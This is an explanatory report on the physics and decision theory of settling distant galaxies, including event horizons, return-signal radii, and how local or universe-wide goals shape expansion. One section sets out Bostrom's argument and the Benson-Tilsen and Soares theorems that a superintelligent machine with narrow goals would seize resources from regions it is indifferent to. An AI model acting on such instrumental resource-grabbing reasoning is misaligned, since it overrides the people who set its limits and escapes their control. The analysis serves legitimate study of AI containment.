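# Local, satiable and universe-wide goals: what each implies for settling distant space

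## Which regions and which goals are in question?

Intergalactic settlement means sending craft from one galaxy to others to build something lasting there. Writers on the subject usually imagine small automatic probes that copy themselves using local material, so that a single landing could be enough to fill a galaxy. No such probe exists, but we can still calculate how far one could go, because the limits come from the expansion of the universe, the speed of light and the speed of the probe, and only the probe's speed depends on engineering.

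Those limits mean that there are billions of galaxies where a probe could found a settlement but from which no signal will ever return. The sender would spend resources on the launch, but after some point in the flight, nothing that happened to the probe could affect anything at home.

Whether an agent has reason to settle distant space depends on its goals. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions for the sake of goals, such as a person, a government, a civilisation or a machine. Goals can be universe-wide, concerning what happens anywhere, or local, concerning only what happens near home. Some are satiable, meaning that they can be fully met, while others always leave room for more. S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated that if a civilisation expands at more than about a quarter of light speed, settlements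 in most of the volume it finally fills will be unable to signal the home galaxy. Such settlements would seem to be worth nothing to an agent with purely local goals, but whether that is right depends on some geometry and on what "purely local" means.

### Expanding space and the event horizon

Nearly every distant galaxy is receding from the Milky Way, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) compares the galaxies to marks on a stretching rubber band. The marks get farther apart because the rubber between them lengthens, not because they move along it.

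This makes ordinary distance awkward for planning a journey, since the distance to the destination grows while the probe is travelling. Cosmologists instead use comoving distance, which they measure on a grid that stretches with space and which they set equal to ordinary distance today. A galaxy that is now 10 billion light years away (a light year is the distance light travels in a year) will still be at a comoving distance of about 10 billion light years in the far future, however far it has receded. Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, uses the term "comoving observers" for observers who move only with the expansion and so keep the same grid coordinates for ever. Real galaxies come close to this, with only modest drift across the grid.

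Atoms, planets and galaxies do not grow as the universe expands, and neither do groups of galaxies held together by gravity. The Milky Way belongs to one such group, the Local Group, which has 54 other known members by Ord's count. Its galaxies will stay in contact with each other, so either the Milky Way or the whole Local Group is a natural choice of "home region" for a goal about home.

The expansion is also speeding up. Astronomers discovered this in the late 1990s and called whatever causes it dark energy. In the standard cosmological model (ΛCDM), the density of dark energy stays constant as space expands, so its share of the universe's energy, about 70 per cent today, will eventually rise to nearly all of it. In the long run, large distances will therefore grow exponentially, doubling about every 12 billion years.

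Exponential growth puts a limit on travel, and one can see why by following a ray of light that leaves the Milky Way today. Each year it crosses one light year of space. On the comoving grid that light year counts in full at first, but once space has doubled in scale it counts for only half as much, and after the next doubling for a quarter. When the growth has become exponential, the ray's progress across the grid in each doubling period is half its progress in the one before. A series that halves at every step has a finite sum (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never gets past 2). So the ray travels for ever and covers only a finite comoving distance. If a(t) is the scale of space at time t relative to today, and c is the speed of light, that distance is

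R_max = ∫ c dt / a(t), taken from today to the infinite future.

Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin (2025), in *Cosmological horizons*, evaluate this integral with the parameters that the Planck satellite team published in 2020 and get 16.59 ± 0.18 billion light years. Ord gives 16.5 billion, and Olson (2016), in *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, gives 16.7 billion from slightly different inputs. Olson's 2022 figure is about 16.6 billion, which all the calculations below use.

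The sphere with this radius is the event horizon. The farthest galaxy that light sent from the Milky Way today can reach is also the farthest from which light sent today can reach the Milky Way. Astronomers normally define the horizon by the incoming light. Ord thinks this has hidden its importance, because the outgoing version marks the limit of everything people could ever do. Davis points out that many visible galaxies already lie beyond the horizon, and that observers on Earth, who see them by light that left billions of years ago, will never see them as they are now.

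Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away recede faster than light, but the event horizon is farther out. Ord notes that some textbooks confuse the two distances. A galaxy 15 billion light years away is receding faster than light, yet a signal sent today will eventually reach it. The gap between the signal and the galaxy widens at first, but the expansion of the space behind the signal also carries it outward, more strongly the farther it gets, until it catches up.

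### The affectable universe

Ord proposed the name "the affectable universe" for the region inside the event horizon because cosmologists had no name for it as a place where one could act. He estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, rounding up from a calculated 17.5 billion because galaxy counts are uncertain. That is less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe, whose radius is 46.4 billion light years.

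The comoving radius of the affectable universe is currently shrinking by about one light year per year. On average, about three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable, though in practice whole groups and clusters leave together. The volume shrinks by only about one part in 5 billion each year. On Ord's figures, a civilisation could wait 50 million years before it lost 1 per cent. It would lose about 20 per cent if it waited a billion years, and about 80 per cent if it waited 10 billion. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain within reach.

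### Three meanings of "causally disconnected"

People call a distant place "causally disconnected" in at least three situations, and for a decision about settlement they are very different.

Some places lie beyond the event horizon, so no probe or message sent today will ever reach them. An agent may care strongly about what happens there, but nothing it launches can change that, so it has no decision to make about sending resources.

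Other places make up the one-way region. A probe launched today could reach such a place and found a settlement, but by then the expansion of the universe would prevent even a light signal from covering the comoving distance home.

Settlements in some regions could communicate with home for a while before losing contact. The Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away, is a nearby example. Ord expects that neighbouring groups of galaxies could complete hundreds of round-trip exchanges before cosmic expansion separates them. A settlement in such a region could therefore exchange a great deal with home, and those exchanges could matter at home.

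Sending resources is in question only for the one-way region and for places where two-way communication is possible for a while. The boundary between them depends on the probes' speed and can be calculated with simple algebra.

### The distance budget

R_max is the comoving distance that light leaving home today can cover before the end of time, 16.6 billion light years. Nothing that leaves home today, or follows from something that did, can get farther than that. In the time a probe at speed v (written as a fraction of light speed) covers a comoving distance r, light would have covered r/v, so anything sent on from the probe's destination can travel at most R_max − r/v farther.

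The greatest distance a probe can reach is the one that uses up everything. Setting r/v equal to R_max gives

reach radius = v R_max.

Now suppose that the settlement sends a signal home at light speed as soon as the probe arrives. The signal has to cover the same distance r, and it costs r. The outward trip and the signal together must fit inside the budget, so r/v + r can be at most R_max. Solving for r gives

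return-signal radius = v R_max / (1 + v).

The one-way region is the shell between the return-signal radius and the reach radius. For probes at nine-tenths of light speed, the reach radius is 0.9 × 16.6, or about 14.9 billion light years, and the return-signal radius is 14.9 / 1.9, or about 7.9 billion. As probe speed approaches light speed, the return-signal radius approaches half of R_max. Ord derives the same limit by asking how far one could travel and still come back, and gets 8.2 billion light years because he uses a slightly smaller horizon.

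A settlement 5 billion light years away, founded by a probe travelling at nine-tenths of light speed, shows how the budget works. The outward trip uses about 5.6 billion of the budget, and the first signal home uses another 5 billion. A reply from home uses 5 billion more, which leaves about 1 billion. The settlers will receive the reply, but their response to it can't reach home. While they wait for the reply, they can keep sending other news until the remaining budget falls below 5 billion.

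If the settlement is 10 billion light years away, the probe uses 11.1 billion of the budget to get there, and the remaining 5.5 billion is much too little for a signal home. Home can still get a message to that galaxy as long as 10 billion of the budget remains, which is until the probe has covered about six-tenths of its journey. So by the time the settlement exists, home can no longer send it a message that will arrive. Olson similarly notes in a comment on the forum LessWrong that, for most distant galaxies, the founders can influence a colony only through what the probe carries and any updates they send early in its flight.

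The two radii differ by a factor of 1 + v, and volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so signals can reach home from a fraction 1/(1 + v)³ of the settled volume. The rest is one-way, because no signal from it can ever reach home. The fraction does not depend on R_max, so a small error in the horizon distance would not affect it.

| Probe speed (fraction of light speed) | Reach radius (billion light years) | Return-signal radius (billion light years) | Share of settled volume that can never signal home |
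|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 0.26 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 14.9 | 7.9 | 85% |
| approaching 1 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 87.5% |

The one-way region makes up half of the reachable volume when probes travel at about 0.26 of light speed (the cube root of 2, minus 1). Olson's 2022 paper gives the same threshold. As the speed approaches that of light, the one-way share approaches seven-eighths. Galaxies are spread fairly evenly on these scales, so roughly the same shares apply to the number of galaxies. With Ord's total of 20 billion galaxies, probes at nine-tenths of light speed could reach roughly 15 billion but could report back from only about 2 billion of them, so most of what a civilisation with fast probes could settle is in the one-way region.

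Increasing travel speed from nine-tenths of light speed to light speed expands the reachable volume by more than a third, and over 90 per cent of the added volume is one-way.

These results rest on two main assumptions. The first is the standard cosmology with constant dark energy; if dark energy changes over time, the radii could be quite different. The second is that the settlement front advances at a constant average speed v. Olson's 2016 paper explains that this means observers in any galaxy along the way would see the front pass through their own surroundings at speed v. A single craft that coasts after launch would not keep a constant speed in this sense, because the expansion of space reduces its momentum and slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. Maintaining its speed would require either continuous thrust or many shorter hops, each beginning with a fresh acceleration. Ord thinks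 hops would be enough, because galaxies are typically millions of light years apart and coasting between them would take much longer than stopping and starting again. Any long stops would still lower the average speed, so v has to account for them.

The formulas also treat matter as evenly distributed, an approximation that Ord considers good only over distances above about 300 million light years. Probes slower than about 2 per cent of light speed would never get that far, so their prospects would depend on which galaxies are nearby.

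Both radii are theoretical upper limits. A signal from just inside the return-signal radius would arrive extremely late, faint and stretched to very long wavelengths, and a receiver might not be able to detect it. The region from which useful signals could reach home is therefore somewhat smaller than the calculated one, by an amount that depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Scope and shape of goals

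Two features of the agent's goal also matter, and they vary independently. Scope is where outcomes count toward the goal, either everywhere or only in a limited region. Shape is how value adds up, either without limit or only up to a point.

To make the definitions exact, suppose the universe is divided into places, and let x_i be the amount at place i of whatever the agent values, such as happy lives, works of art or paperclips. Each place has a weight w_i, and X is the sum of all the products w_i x_i. The agent tries to maximize its utility, which is some function f(X).

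A goal's scope depends on the weight w_i it gives to each place. An aggregative goal adds up the value of outcomes wherever they occur, so w_i is 1 for every place in the universe. The satisfaction of a spatially local goal depends only on what happens inside one limited region, here the home region, so w_i is 0 for every place outside it. Some goals fall in between, with weights that fade gradually with distance, but these are not purely local because even a distant galaxy has a weight above zero.

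The function f determines a goal's shape. If the goal is unlimited, f(X) is X, so the billionth unit of value counts as much as the first. If the goal is satiable, f has an upper limit, and economists and philosophers call it a bounded utility function. A satiable goal may be satisficing, which means it is fully met once X reaches some threshold, and f is flat beyond that point. Alternatively, f may approach its limit gradually without reaching it, in which case the agent always prefers a little more, but by an ever smaller margin.

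All four combinations occur in everyday life. A donor who wants as few children as possible to die of malaria, in any country, has a goal that counts outcomes everywhere and has no limit until no child dies of it. A scholar who wants an old epic poem to survive also counts outcomes everywhere, since any library in the world will do, but one safe copy is enough. A gardener who wants as many kinds of bird as possible to nest in her own garden has a local goal without a limit, because she would always welcome another species but doesn't count the birds next door. A householder who wants the living room at 20 degrees has a local, satiable goal.

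Whether a goal is local or aggregative is a separate question from whether it is selfish or generous. Someone devoted to the welfare of every person in the Milky Way, but indifferent to anyone outside it, has a local goal on this definition. An agent that wants as many copies of itself as possible, anywhere in the universe, has an aggregative one.

The region where a goal counts outcomes can differ from the region where the agent has to act. A gardener who cares only about the birds at home may order seeds from another continent, but the order matters to her only for its effect on those birds.

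The hardest cases to sort are goals about knowledge. Suppose two people both say that they want a far-off settlement to flourish. One would count the project a success even if no one at home ever found out. The other wants to hear that the settlement is flourishing. Hearing happens at home, so the second person's goal is local, although it sounds like a goal about somewhere else. Inside the return-signal radius, the two might never notice the difference, because news of any success can reach home. In the one-way region, a settlement can flourish but no news of it will ever reach home, so only the first person's goal can be met.

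## How far out does an agent with purely local goals have reason to go?

An agent whose goals concern only its home region may still want distant galaxies as a means to those goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for this in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass people at almost every intellectual task. He argued that a machine whose final goals concerned only one small volume of space, such as its home planet, would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos.

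Bostrom (2012) had already made this argument more fully in *The Superintelligent Will*. The machine could use extra resources to build computers that work out better ways of arranging things at home, and to build stronger defences around the place it cares about. Each further galaxy would probably add less than the one before, but acquiring it would also take fewer resources. Because the probes copy themselves, the machine has to build and launch only one successful probe. Even a marginal gain could then be worth having, and Bostrom thinks the expansion might continue indefinitely.

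Discounting the future would not stop the agent either, even if it made a galaxy acquired 100 million years from now worth very little to the agent today. Bostrom points out that the value of the resources used to launch a probe 100 million years from now shrinks by the same factor, so the comparison between those resources and the gain stays roughly the same.

He concludes that, for an extremely wide range of final goals, an agent would keep expanding until the accelerating universe put the remaining galaxies physically out of reach. That limit is this report's reach radius, which is 14.9 billion light years for probes travelling at nine-tenths of light speed. He makes exceptions for agents that lack cheap probes or have powerful competitors.

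If Bostrom is right, a goal about one planet does not keep an agent on that planet. Olson suggests in the Aeon magazine essay *Capturing the cosmos* that instructions confining an AI to a small region of spacetime should not be especially hard to get right. Those instructions would have to restrict where the AI acts, because restricting what it cares about would not be enough.

### When does an indifferent agent take resources?

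*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this kind of behaviour mathematically. The model's universe consists of a finite number, n, of regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and a region's next state depends only on its present state and the action taken there. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the share it gives a region determines what it can do there. Whatever the region yields goes back into the pool, and the agent can use it in any region at the next step.

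The agent's utility is a sum over regions, evaluated at the end:

U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n),

where s_i is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to region i if U_i has the same value whatever state the region is in. For an agent with a spatially local goal, every region outside home is like that. Regions affect each other only through the pool, so anything the agent does in a region to which it is indifferent must be for the sake of resources it can use elsewhere.

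Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region where every action returns at least the resources put into it and at least one is not null. They have in mind projects like building solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as was used to make them.

Their main theorem starts from u, the highest utility that the agent can get from all the regions other than i without any resources from i. Suppose there is a strategy b for those other regions and a cheap lunch c in region i that meet three conditions:

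1. c is compatible with b, meaning that c uses only resources that b does not allocate to the other regions.
2. At every step, the resources gained from region i through c, not counting those put in, include all the extra resources that b needs.
3. b achieves a utility greater than u.

Then, if the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy includes at least one non-null action there. The agent takes resources from the region because every strategy that leaves it alone does worse.

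A second theorem covers an agent that cares a little about region i. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the result still holds as long as b achieves more than u + Δ. A weaker theorem doesn't require the resources to be useful. If the agent is indifferent to region i and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region, though leaving it alone may be equally good.

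In a toy example from the paper, each region is a row of m bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, which it is indifferent to. If the other regions start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in that one region.

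Benson-Tilsen and Soares were thinking mainly of machines that might strip the Earth of resources. They say their theorems are not mathematically difficult, but they add to Bostrom's argument a clear list of the conditions it requires. According to their summary, an agent strips a region it doesn't care about whenever doing so "yields net resources". Their model assumes that resources taken from any region are available in all the others one step later. That is a reasonable simplification for a planet or a solar system, but not over billions of light years.

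### Why the value falls to exactly zero

Olson answered Bostrom in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*. Bostrom allows for steeply diminishing returns, but expansion can still be worthwhile if the resources it requires fall just as fast. Olson argues that the returns to a purely local goal are exactly zero beyond the return-signal radius, so expanding further isn't worth even the smallest amount of resources, and expansion would presumably stop there. For very fast probes, up to seven-eighths of the volume they could settle would be worthless to Bostrom's machine.

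In the formal model, the problem comes from combining the second and third conditions. All the utility of an agent with a local goal comes from the home region. Resources from a galaxy in the one-way region can support projects there and in some other galaxies, but not at home. So any strategy that those resources make possible leaves home no better off than it could have been without them, and the agent's utility can't exceed u. Sending the probe also uses material and energy from home that never come back.

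The theorem gives conditions under which an agent will take resources, but their failure doesn't prove that the agent will stay away. We can show that it will by comparing any plan that includes a launch from home into the one-way region with the same plan without the launch. Everything at home can go as before, and the agent keeps the resources it would have used on the probe. The plan without the launch is therefore at least as good, and it is better if those resources have any use at home.

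A small change to the toy universe shows the same thing. Suppose that energy released in the exceptional region can be spent only there, and that the agent must send in one unit of energy from elsewhere before it can burn the first bit. Burning the region then adds no 1s where the agent wants them. The agent leaves the region alone because it could use that unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 at home.

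All this assumes that launches use up resources home could have used, which is true of launches from home but not of all launches. A settlement 5 billion light years away can signal home until only 5 billion light years of the distance budget remain. After that, its galaxy still contains a great deal of matter, but none of it can benefit home. If the settlement uses some of that matter to launch more probes at nine-tenths of light speed, they can travel another 4.5 billion light years, well into the one-way region, and home loses nothing. A purely local goal gives no reason for or against launching them. Olson's argument therefore rules out expansion that uses up resources home could have used, but leaves open what a settlement should do once it can no longer signal home.

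Bostrom's argument also doesn't limit an agent with local goals to the space near home. Probes travelling at nine-tenths of light speed could reach about 2 billion galaxies and still get a signal back, and his reasons could apply to all of those galaxies. How many are worth settling depends on what a settlement can send back.

### What can a settlement do for home?

By definition, nothing that happens in the one-way region after the probe arrives can affect home. If the physics is right, this rules out every kind of benefit to home, including ones nobody has thought of. Closer in, some benefits run out at much shorter distances than others.

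**News and computing.** A settlement founded inside the return-signal radius can send home at least one piece of news or the answer to one question. If the settlement is right at the limit, the question has to arrive no later than the probe. For a probe travelling at nine-tenths of light speed, the agent must either put the question aboard or radio it during the first tenth of the flight.

Work that needs supervision has to be closer. If the settlement and home take turns sending n signals in all, starting with the settlement, Olson's formula for the greatest possible distance is

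R_n = v R_max / (1 + vn).

He estimates that about 2,770 successive signals could pass between the Milky Way and a settlement in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, about 6 million light years away. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, he estimates around 70.

News also has to arrive while the agent can still use it. Bostrom notes that, in the usual formal models, information that will never affect any of an agent's decisions is worth nothing to it. An answer that arrives after the agent's home has run out of energy would be worthless for this reason.

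A probe bound for the one-way region could report what it saw along the way, but nothing it sent after crossing the return-signal radius would reach home. Home could get the same reports from a probe that stopped at that radius.

**Energy.** A settlement might convert its galaxy's matter into light and beam it home. The light would lose energy on the way, because the expansion of space stretches its waves. In an exponentially expanding universe, the remaining distance budget halves each time space doubles in scale, so the fraction of the energy that survives is close to the budget left when the light arrives divided by the budget left when it set out. If the budget is B when the settlement sends the light, and home is r away, then

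fraction of energy received ≈ 1 − r/B.

If a probe travelling at nine-tenths of light speed founds a settlement 5 billion light years away, B is about 11 billion light years on arrival, so about 55 per cent of the energy gets through. At 7 billion light years about 21 per cent gets through, and at the return-signal radius none does. The share falls the longer the settlement waits to send, because B keeps shrinking. The settlement at 5 billion light years could keep sending for about 14 billion years.

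Suppose, very optimistically, that every settlement inside the return-signal radius could, on arrival, convert its whole galaxy into a beam aimed at home. Home would then receive about 5 per cent of the energy in the volume that the probes could settle. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a paper on civilisations that save their energy for a colder universe, points out that light carries momentum, so a galaxy that turns itself into light has to send half of it in the opposite direction. This reduces home's share to less than 3 per cent. The practical total would be lower still, because conversion takes time and no beam is perfectly aimed.

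**Matter.** If cargo travels home at the same speed v as the probe travelled out, each trip uses r/v of the budget. The two trips together use 2r/v, which can't exceed R_max, so the greatest distance is

matter-return radius = v R_max / 2.

Fast probes can bring cargo home from almost as far away as they can send a signal home. Slow probes can do so from only about half as far, because the signal travels at light speed while the cargo travels slowly.

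The formula leaves out fuel. Sandberg and colleagues estimated how much mass would be left after a galaxy used part of itself as propellant to return, assuming a perfect rocket whose exhaust leaves at the speed of light. If the machinery were already in place everywhere, about 35 per cent of the mass in the reachable volume would arrive. When they allowed time for light-speed probes to get there first, the figure fell to 7.7 per cent. These are rough upper estimates, because they treated the expansion more simply than in the distance budget and ignored the fuel needed for braking. If gas and dark matter can't serve as propellant, the yield is about a hundred times lower.

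| What home receives | Greatest distance | Probe at 0.1 c | Probe at 0.5 c | Probe at 0.9 c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first piece of news | v R_max / (1 + v) | 1.5 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| At least half of the energy beamed on arrival | v R_max / (1 + 2v) | 1.4 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Matter sent back at the probe's own speed | v R_max / 2 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| The answer to a question prompted by the first news | v R_max / (1 + 3v) | 1.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

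(Distances are in billions of light years, and c is the speed of light.)

Bostrom's machine wanted fortifications as well as computers. It might seem that more distant fortifications would always add a little protection, because the machine could occupy a far-off galaxy before an enemy there could attack.

The limit that Ord describes applies equally to outgoing and incoming signals, today and at any later time, so it also restricts how far an enemy can travel towards home. Suppose a probe at nine-tenths of light speed founds a settlement 10 billion light years away. When it arrives, anything leaving that galaxy can cover at most another 5.5 billion light years. A rival that sets out from there for home at that moment, at almost the speed of light, would fall 4.5 billion light years short. The settlement could destroy the rival's whole fleet without making home any safer, because the fleet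 could never have reached home.

A rival that left the same galaxy earlier might well reach home, but it would be gone before the settlers arrived, so they could not stop it. The settlers would not help against an attacker from farther out that only passed through, either. If it passed before they arrived, they would be too late to stop it, and if it passed afterwards, it could not reach home.

The agent can stop attackers closer to home. Suppose it sends probes from home today in every direction at speed v, and an attacker sets out towards home at speed u. If the attacker can reach home, it must meet the outgoing probes within a distance of R_max / (1/v + 1/u) from home. Since u can't exceed the speed of light, this distance is never more than the return-signal radius. Every attacker that can reach home therefore passes through the inner region while the agent's probes are there or after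 they have settled it, so fortifying the one-way region would add no protection.

Sandberg and colleagues also suggest that when large civilisations meet and have to agree on a border, keeping it could in principle "be left to physics", because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. An agent worried only about its home might welcome the growing gaps between groups of galaxies, since they eventually protect it from everyone outside its own group.

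The value of all these benefits to home declines with distance before it reaches zero, because energy arrives weaker, matter arrives in smaller amounts, and answers arrive later. The resources needed to send a probe don't decline in the same way, so an agent with a local goal would normally stop somewhere inside the return-signal radius, which is the farthest it could have reason to go.

### Bringing the stars home

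Sandberg and colleagues think a civilisation whose values depend on causal contact has little to gain beyond the largest gravitationally bound group of galaxies it can settle. Such a civilisation could enlarge that group, and Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, worked out how to do this by moving stars into the Local Group before cosmic expansion carries them away.

In Hooper's plan, probes spread outward and surround each star they reach with a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects most or all of a star's light. The civilisation then uses that energy to push the star towards home. A mirror that reflected the light in one direction would be far too weak, because after a billion years it would bring a star like the Sun to only about 70 millionths of light speed. Using part of the star's own mass as propellant could in principle do much better, though Hooper leaves the design of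 such an engine to the advanced civilisation. With perfect efficiency, a billion years of the Sun's light is enough to bring the Sun to 1.2 per cent of light speed.

Hooper finds that the best stars to move have between 0.2 and 1 times the mass of the Sun. Heavy stars burn out before they arrive, and very light ones produce too little power to overcome the expansion of space. With a top speed of 10 per cent of light speed, the civilisation could gather these stars from up to about 160 million light years away, and a few from as far as 210 million. At 1 per cent, the limit is about 65 million light years.

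At a tenth of light speed, the distance budget would allow matter to return from 830 million light years away, about four times Hooper's maximum. His limit is tighter because stars take billions of years to accelerate and age as they travel. At 1 per cent of light speed, the two limits are much closer (83 million light years for the distance budget and 65 million for Hooper) because the lower top speed restricts the distance more.

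A sphere 210 million light years in radius is only about two-millionths of the affectable universe by volume. Even so, Hooper estimates that his plan could make the Local Group several thousand times brighter 30 billion years from now than it would otherwise be. An agent that wants as much energy as possible at home would therefore have a lot to do in a comparatively tiny region. Hooper assumes that an advanced civilisation would want to maximise its usable energy, but an agent whose local goal was easier to satisfy might leave the stars where they are.

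In *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, the astronomer Abraham Loeb (2018) proposed that a civilisation move to a cluster of galaxies instead of moving stars. He objected that nobody knows how to move stars, and that stars like the Sun, which have enough power to make the journey, shine for only about 10 billion years. Small stars last far longer but are too weak to travel such distances in time. Clusters already hold the equivalent of a thousand Milky Ways, and gravity will keep them together as the universe expands. Their small stars could keep a civilisation warm for up to 10 trillion years. The nearest cluster is Virgo, and the Coma cluster is about six times as far away.

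Hooper and Loeb both asked how a civilisation could secure energy for the distant future, but their answers suit different goals. Loeb's plan of moving to Virgo doesn't suit a goal about the Milky Way, because it abandons the only place that counts. But if the goal is about the civilisation's own surroundings, wherever those are, his plan provides much of what Hooper's does without moving any stars.

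### Rewards for the act of launching

The benefits discussed so far all come from the settlement. A launch can also have effects at home, and those don't depend on how far the probe is going.

In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson argues that effects of this kind are the most likely reason for anyone to start settling other galaxies. The direct returns all happen far away and in the distant future. Even a picture from the nearest big galaxy would take at least 5 million years to arrive, long after the people who paid for the launch had died. In their own lifetimes, they would get a sense of purpose from taking part in a story that spans billions of years. He compares this to the early space programme, whose real product, in his view, was a new kind of meaning. He expects the groups that eventually launch such probes to resemble religions, and quite possibly cults.

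An agent with a local goal can value all of this. If a launch makes people at home happier or more united, that counts, even if the probe is going to the one-way region. Olson's zero applies to what the settlement does, and the celebrations at home happen even if no settlement follows.

But a probe can provide this benefit without arriving, or even working. Suppose a government cares only about the contentment of its own citizens. A probe that fails after a million years does as much for them as one that fills a galaxy, as long as nobody at home expected to hear from it. The government would have no reason to pay for reliability beyond what the citizens could check, and a convincing fake would serve it just as well. A much shorter mission might also inspire people just as much.

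The people taking part in the launch may not have purely local goals, even if the government that pays for it does. Olson expects them to need an overpowering moral imperative, and a person moved by one presumably thinks it matters what becomes of those galaxies. Participants with purely local goals could still enjoy the launch as a spectacle, as people enjoy fireworks.

### Goals that travel with the agent

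A local goal may concern a fixed place, such as the Milky Way, or the agent's surroundings, wherever the agent is. The difference matters only if the agent travels or copies itself. Settling other galaxies involves travelling or copying, so the two kinds of goal can give an agent reason to do opposite things.

The simplest case is a traveller who goes with the probe and leaves nobody behind. If its goal concerns only its own surroundings, it must be able to reach its destination, but nothing has to come back, so the return-signal radius doesn't matter. It could settle anywhere within the reach radius, including the one-way region, if it expected to do better there than at home. But it would need a good reason to travel billions of light years when Virgo and Coma are so much closer.

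Copying is more complicated, because the same local goal can refer to different places. Suppose the founder stays at home and sends a copy of itself to a galaxy 5 billion light years away at nine-tenths of light speed. Both would describe their goal as "I want things to go well near me," but the founder's goal is about the Milky Way and the copy's is about its new galaxy. The copy has the same reasons as Bostrom's machine to gather resources, but it would use them for its new galaxy.

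It also has its own distance budget. The journey used about 5.6 billion light years of the original 16.6 billion, which leaves 11 billion. Putting that into the formula for the return-signal radius gives

0.9 × 11.0 / 1.9 ≈ 5.2 billion light years.

The copy therefore has reason to send probes up to 5.2 billion light years from its galaxy. Those that continue directly away from the founder can end up 10.2 billion light years from the Milky Way, beyond the founder's own limit of 7.9 billion. If one of them carries another copy with the same kind of goal, that copy has 5.2 billion light years of budget left and a return-signal radius of 2.5 billion, which extends the chain to 12.7 billion light years from the Milky Way. The next link extends it to 13.9 billion. Each step is smaller than the last by a constant factor of v/(1 + v), or about 0.47, so the chain's distance from the Milky Way approaches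 14.9 billion light years, which is the founder's reach radius.

A chain of agents with purely local goals can settle practically everything that an agent with a universe-wide goal would, even if each goes no farther than its own goal justifies and none of them wants that result.

The founder would have reason to prevent a copy from keeping a galaxy's energy for itself when the copy could send that energy home. Bostrom argues that agents generally have reason to keep their final goals unchanged, because a future self that wants something else will do less for the present goal. The same reasoning applies to copies. To preserve what it wants, the founder has to replace "near me" in the goal with the name or coordinates of the Milky Way before the launch.

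The founder might instead care about all its copies and want things to go well around each of them. Its goal would then no longer be local in the sense used here, because the founder would care about any galaxy where there might be a copy, and that could be any galaxy within reach.

Olson describes a more general version of the chain in his 2022 paper. If the inhabitants of each settled galaxy independently find some value in settling the nearest empty ones, expansion doesn't have to stop at the founder's return-signal radius. The settlers don't need to be copies of the founder or share its goals, and their values can drift over billions of years as long as each new settlement has some reason to expand further. A single agent trying to direct the whole expansion for its own benefit, however, would need its goals to stay the same across all that time and distance.

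Short steps also make it easier for purely local goals to give each settlement a reason to continue. Suppose the next group of galaxies is always 10 million light years away and probes travel at nine-tenths of light speed. The next group then stays inside a settlement's own return-signal radius until only about 21 million light years of the budget remain. By then the chain could have come within about 20 million light years of the founder's reach radius, a gap of little more than a tenth of 1 per cent of that radius.

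Local goals can keep settlement spreading from one galaxy to the next only if the new settlers at each step start to care about their own galaxy. If they remain loyal to the galaxy that sent them, they will send their new galaxy's energy back there and have no reason of their own to go further. Settlers who put their own surroundings first would be less useful to those who sent them, but they would keep the chain going. A founder that cared only about the Milky Way would have reason to create settlements close enough to send something back, but would gain nothing from those farther out.

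## Why would an agent that values outcomes everywhere settle places it can never see?

For an agent with an aggregative goal, the settlement itself is the benefit. A million happy lives in a galaxy 10 billion light years away add as much to the total as a million happy lives at home, whether or not anyone at home ever hears about them. So Olson's result of zero for purely local goals doesn't apply, and the agent may have reason to send probes as far as the reach radius.

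The best-known goal of this kind in ethics is the total view, on which an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applied it to the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Local Group. He estimated that the supercluster has about 10¹³ stars and assumed that 10 billion people could live around an average star. On those figures, each second of delay in settling it means losing more than 10 trillion possible lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

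The whole supercluster is well inside the return-signal radius, so Bostrom's example doesn't require anyone to value what they can never see. But his reasoning doesn't depend on news coming back. He states two conditions, that one person's welfare must not count for less because many other people are also happy or because it comes later. He takes for granted a third, that it must not count for less because of where it is. If all three hold, his argument extends to the one-way region, which contains about 12 billion galaxies for probes at nine-tenths of light speed. On his conservative figure, a single galaxy of 100 billion stars has room for 10²¹ people at a time, more than a hundred billion times the present population of the Earth. He adds that the goal needn't be perfectly aggregative, as long as some significant part of what it values adds up this way.

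Caring about people everywhere does not by itself give an agent a reason to settle these places. Bostrom also discusses "person-affecting" views, on which we owe something to people who exist or will exist, but it is no loss if a possible person never exists. Someone with this view has no reason to fill an empty galaxy for the sake of those who would live there. They might still favour settlement for the sake of people alive today, who could conceivably live long enough to enjoy it, but in the one-way region those people would have to make the journey themselves. Views that rank outcomes by average welfare can give a different answer, depending on who else the universe contains. In an infinite universe, total welfare may not be defined.

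*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* compares settlements beyond the return-signal radius to remote descendants. Olson notes that people often have children partly for practical reasons, such as support in old age, but that they also want to leave a better world to remote descendants, who can't support them. He concludes that descendants matter for their own sake, and that settlements beyond the radius could too.

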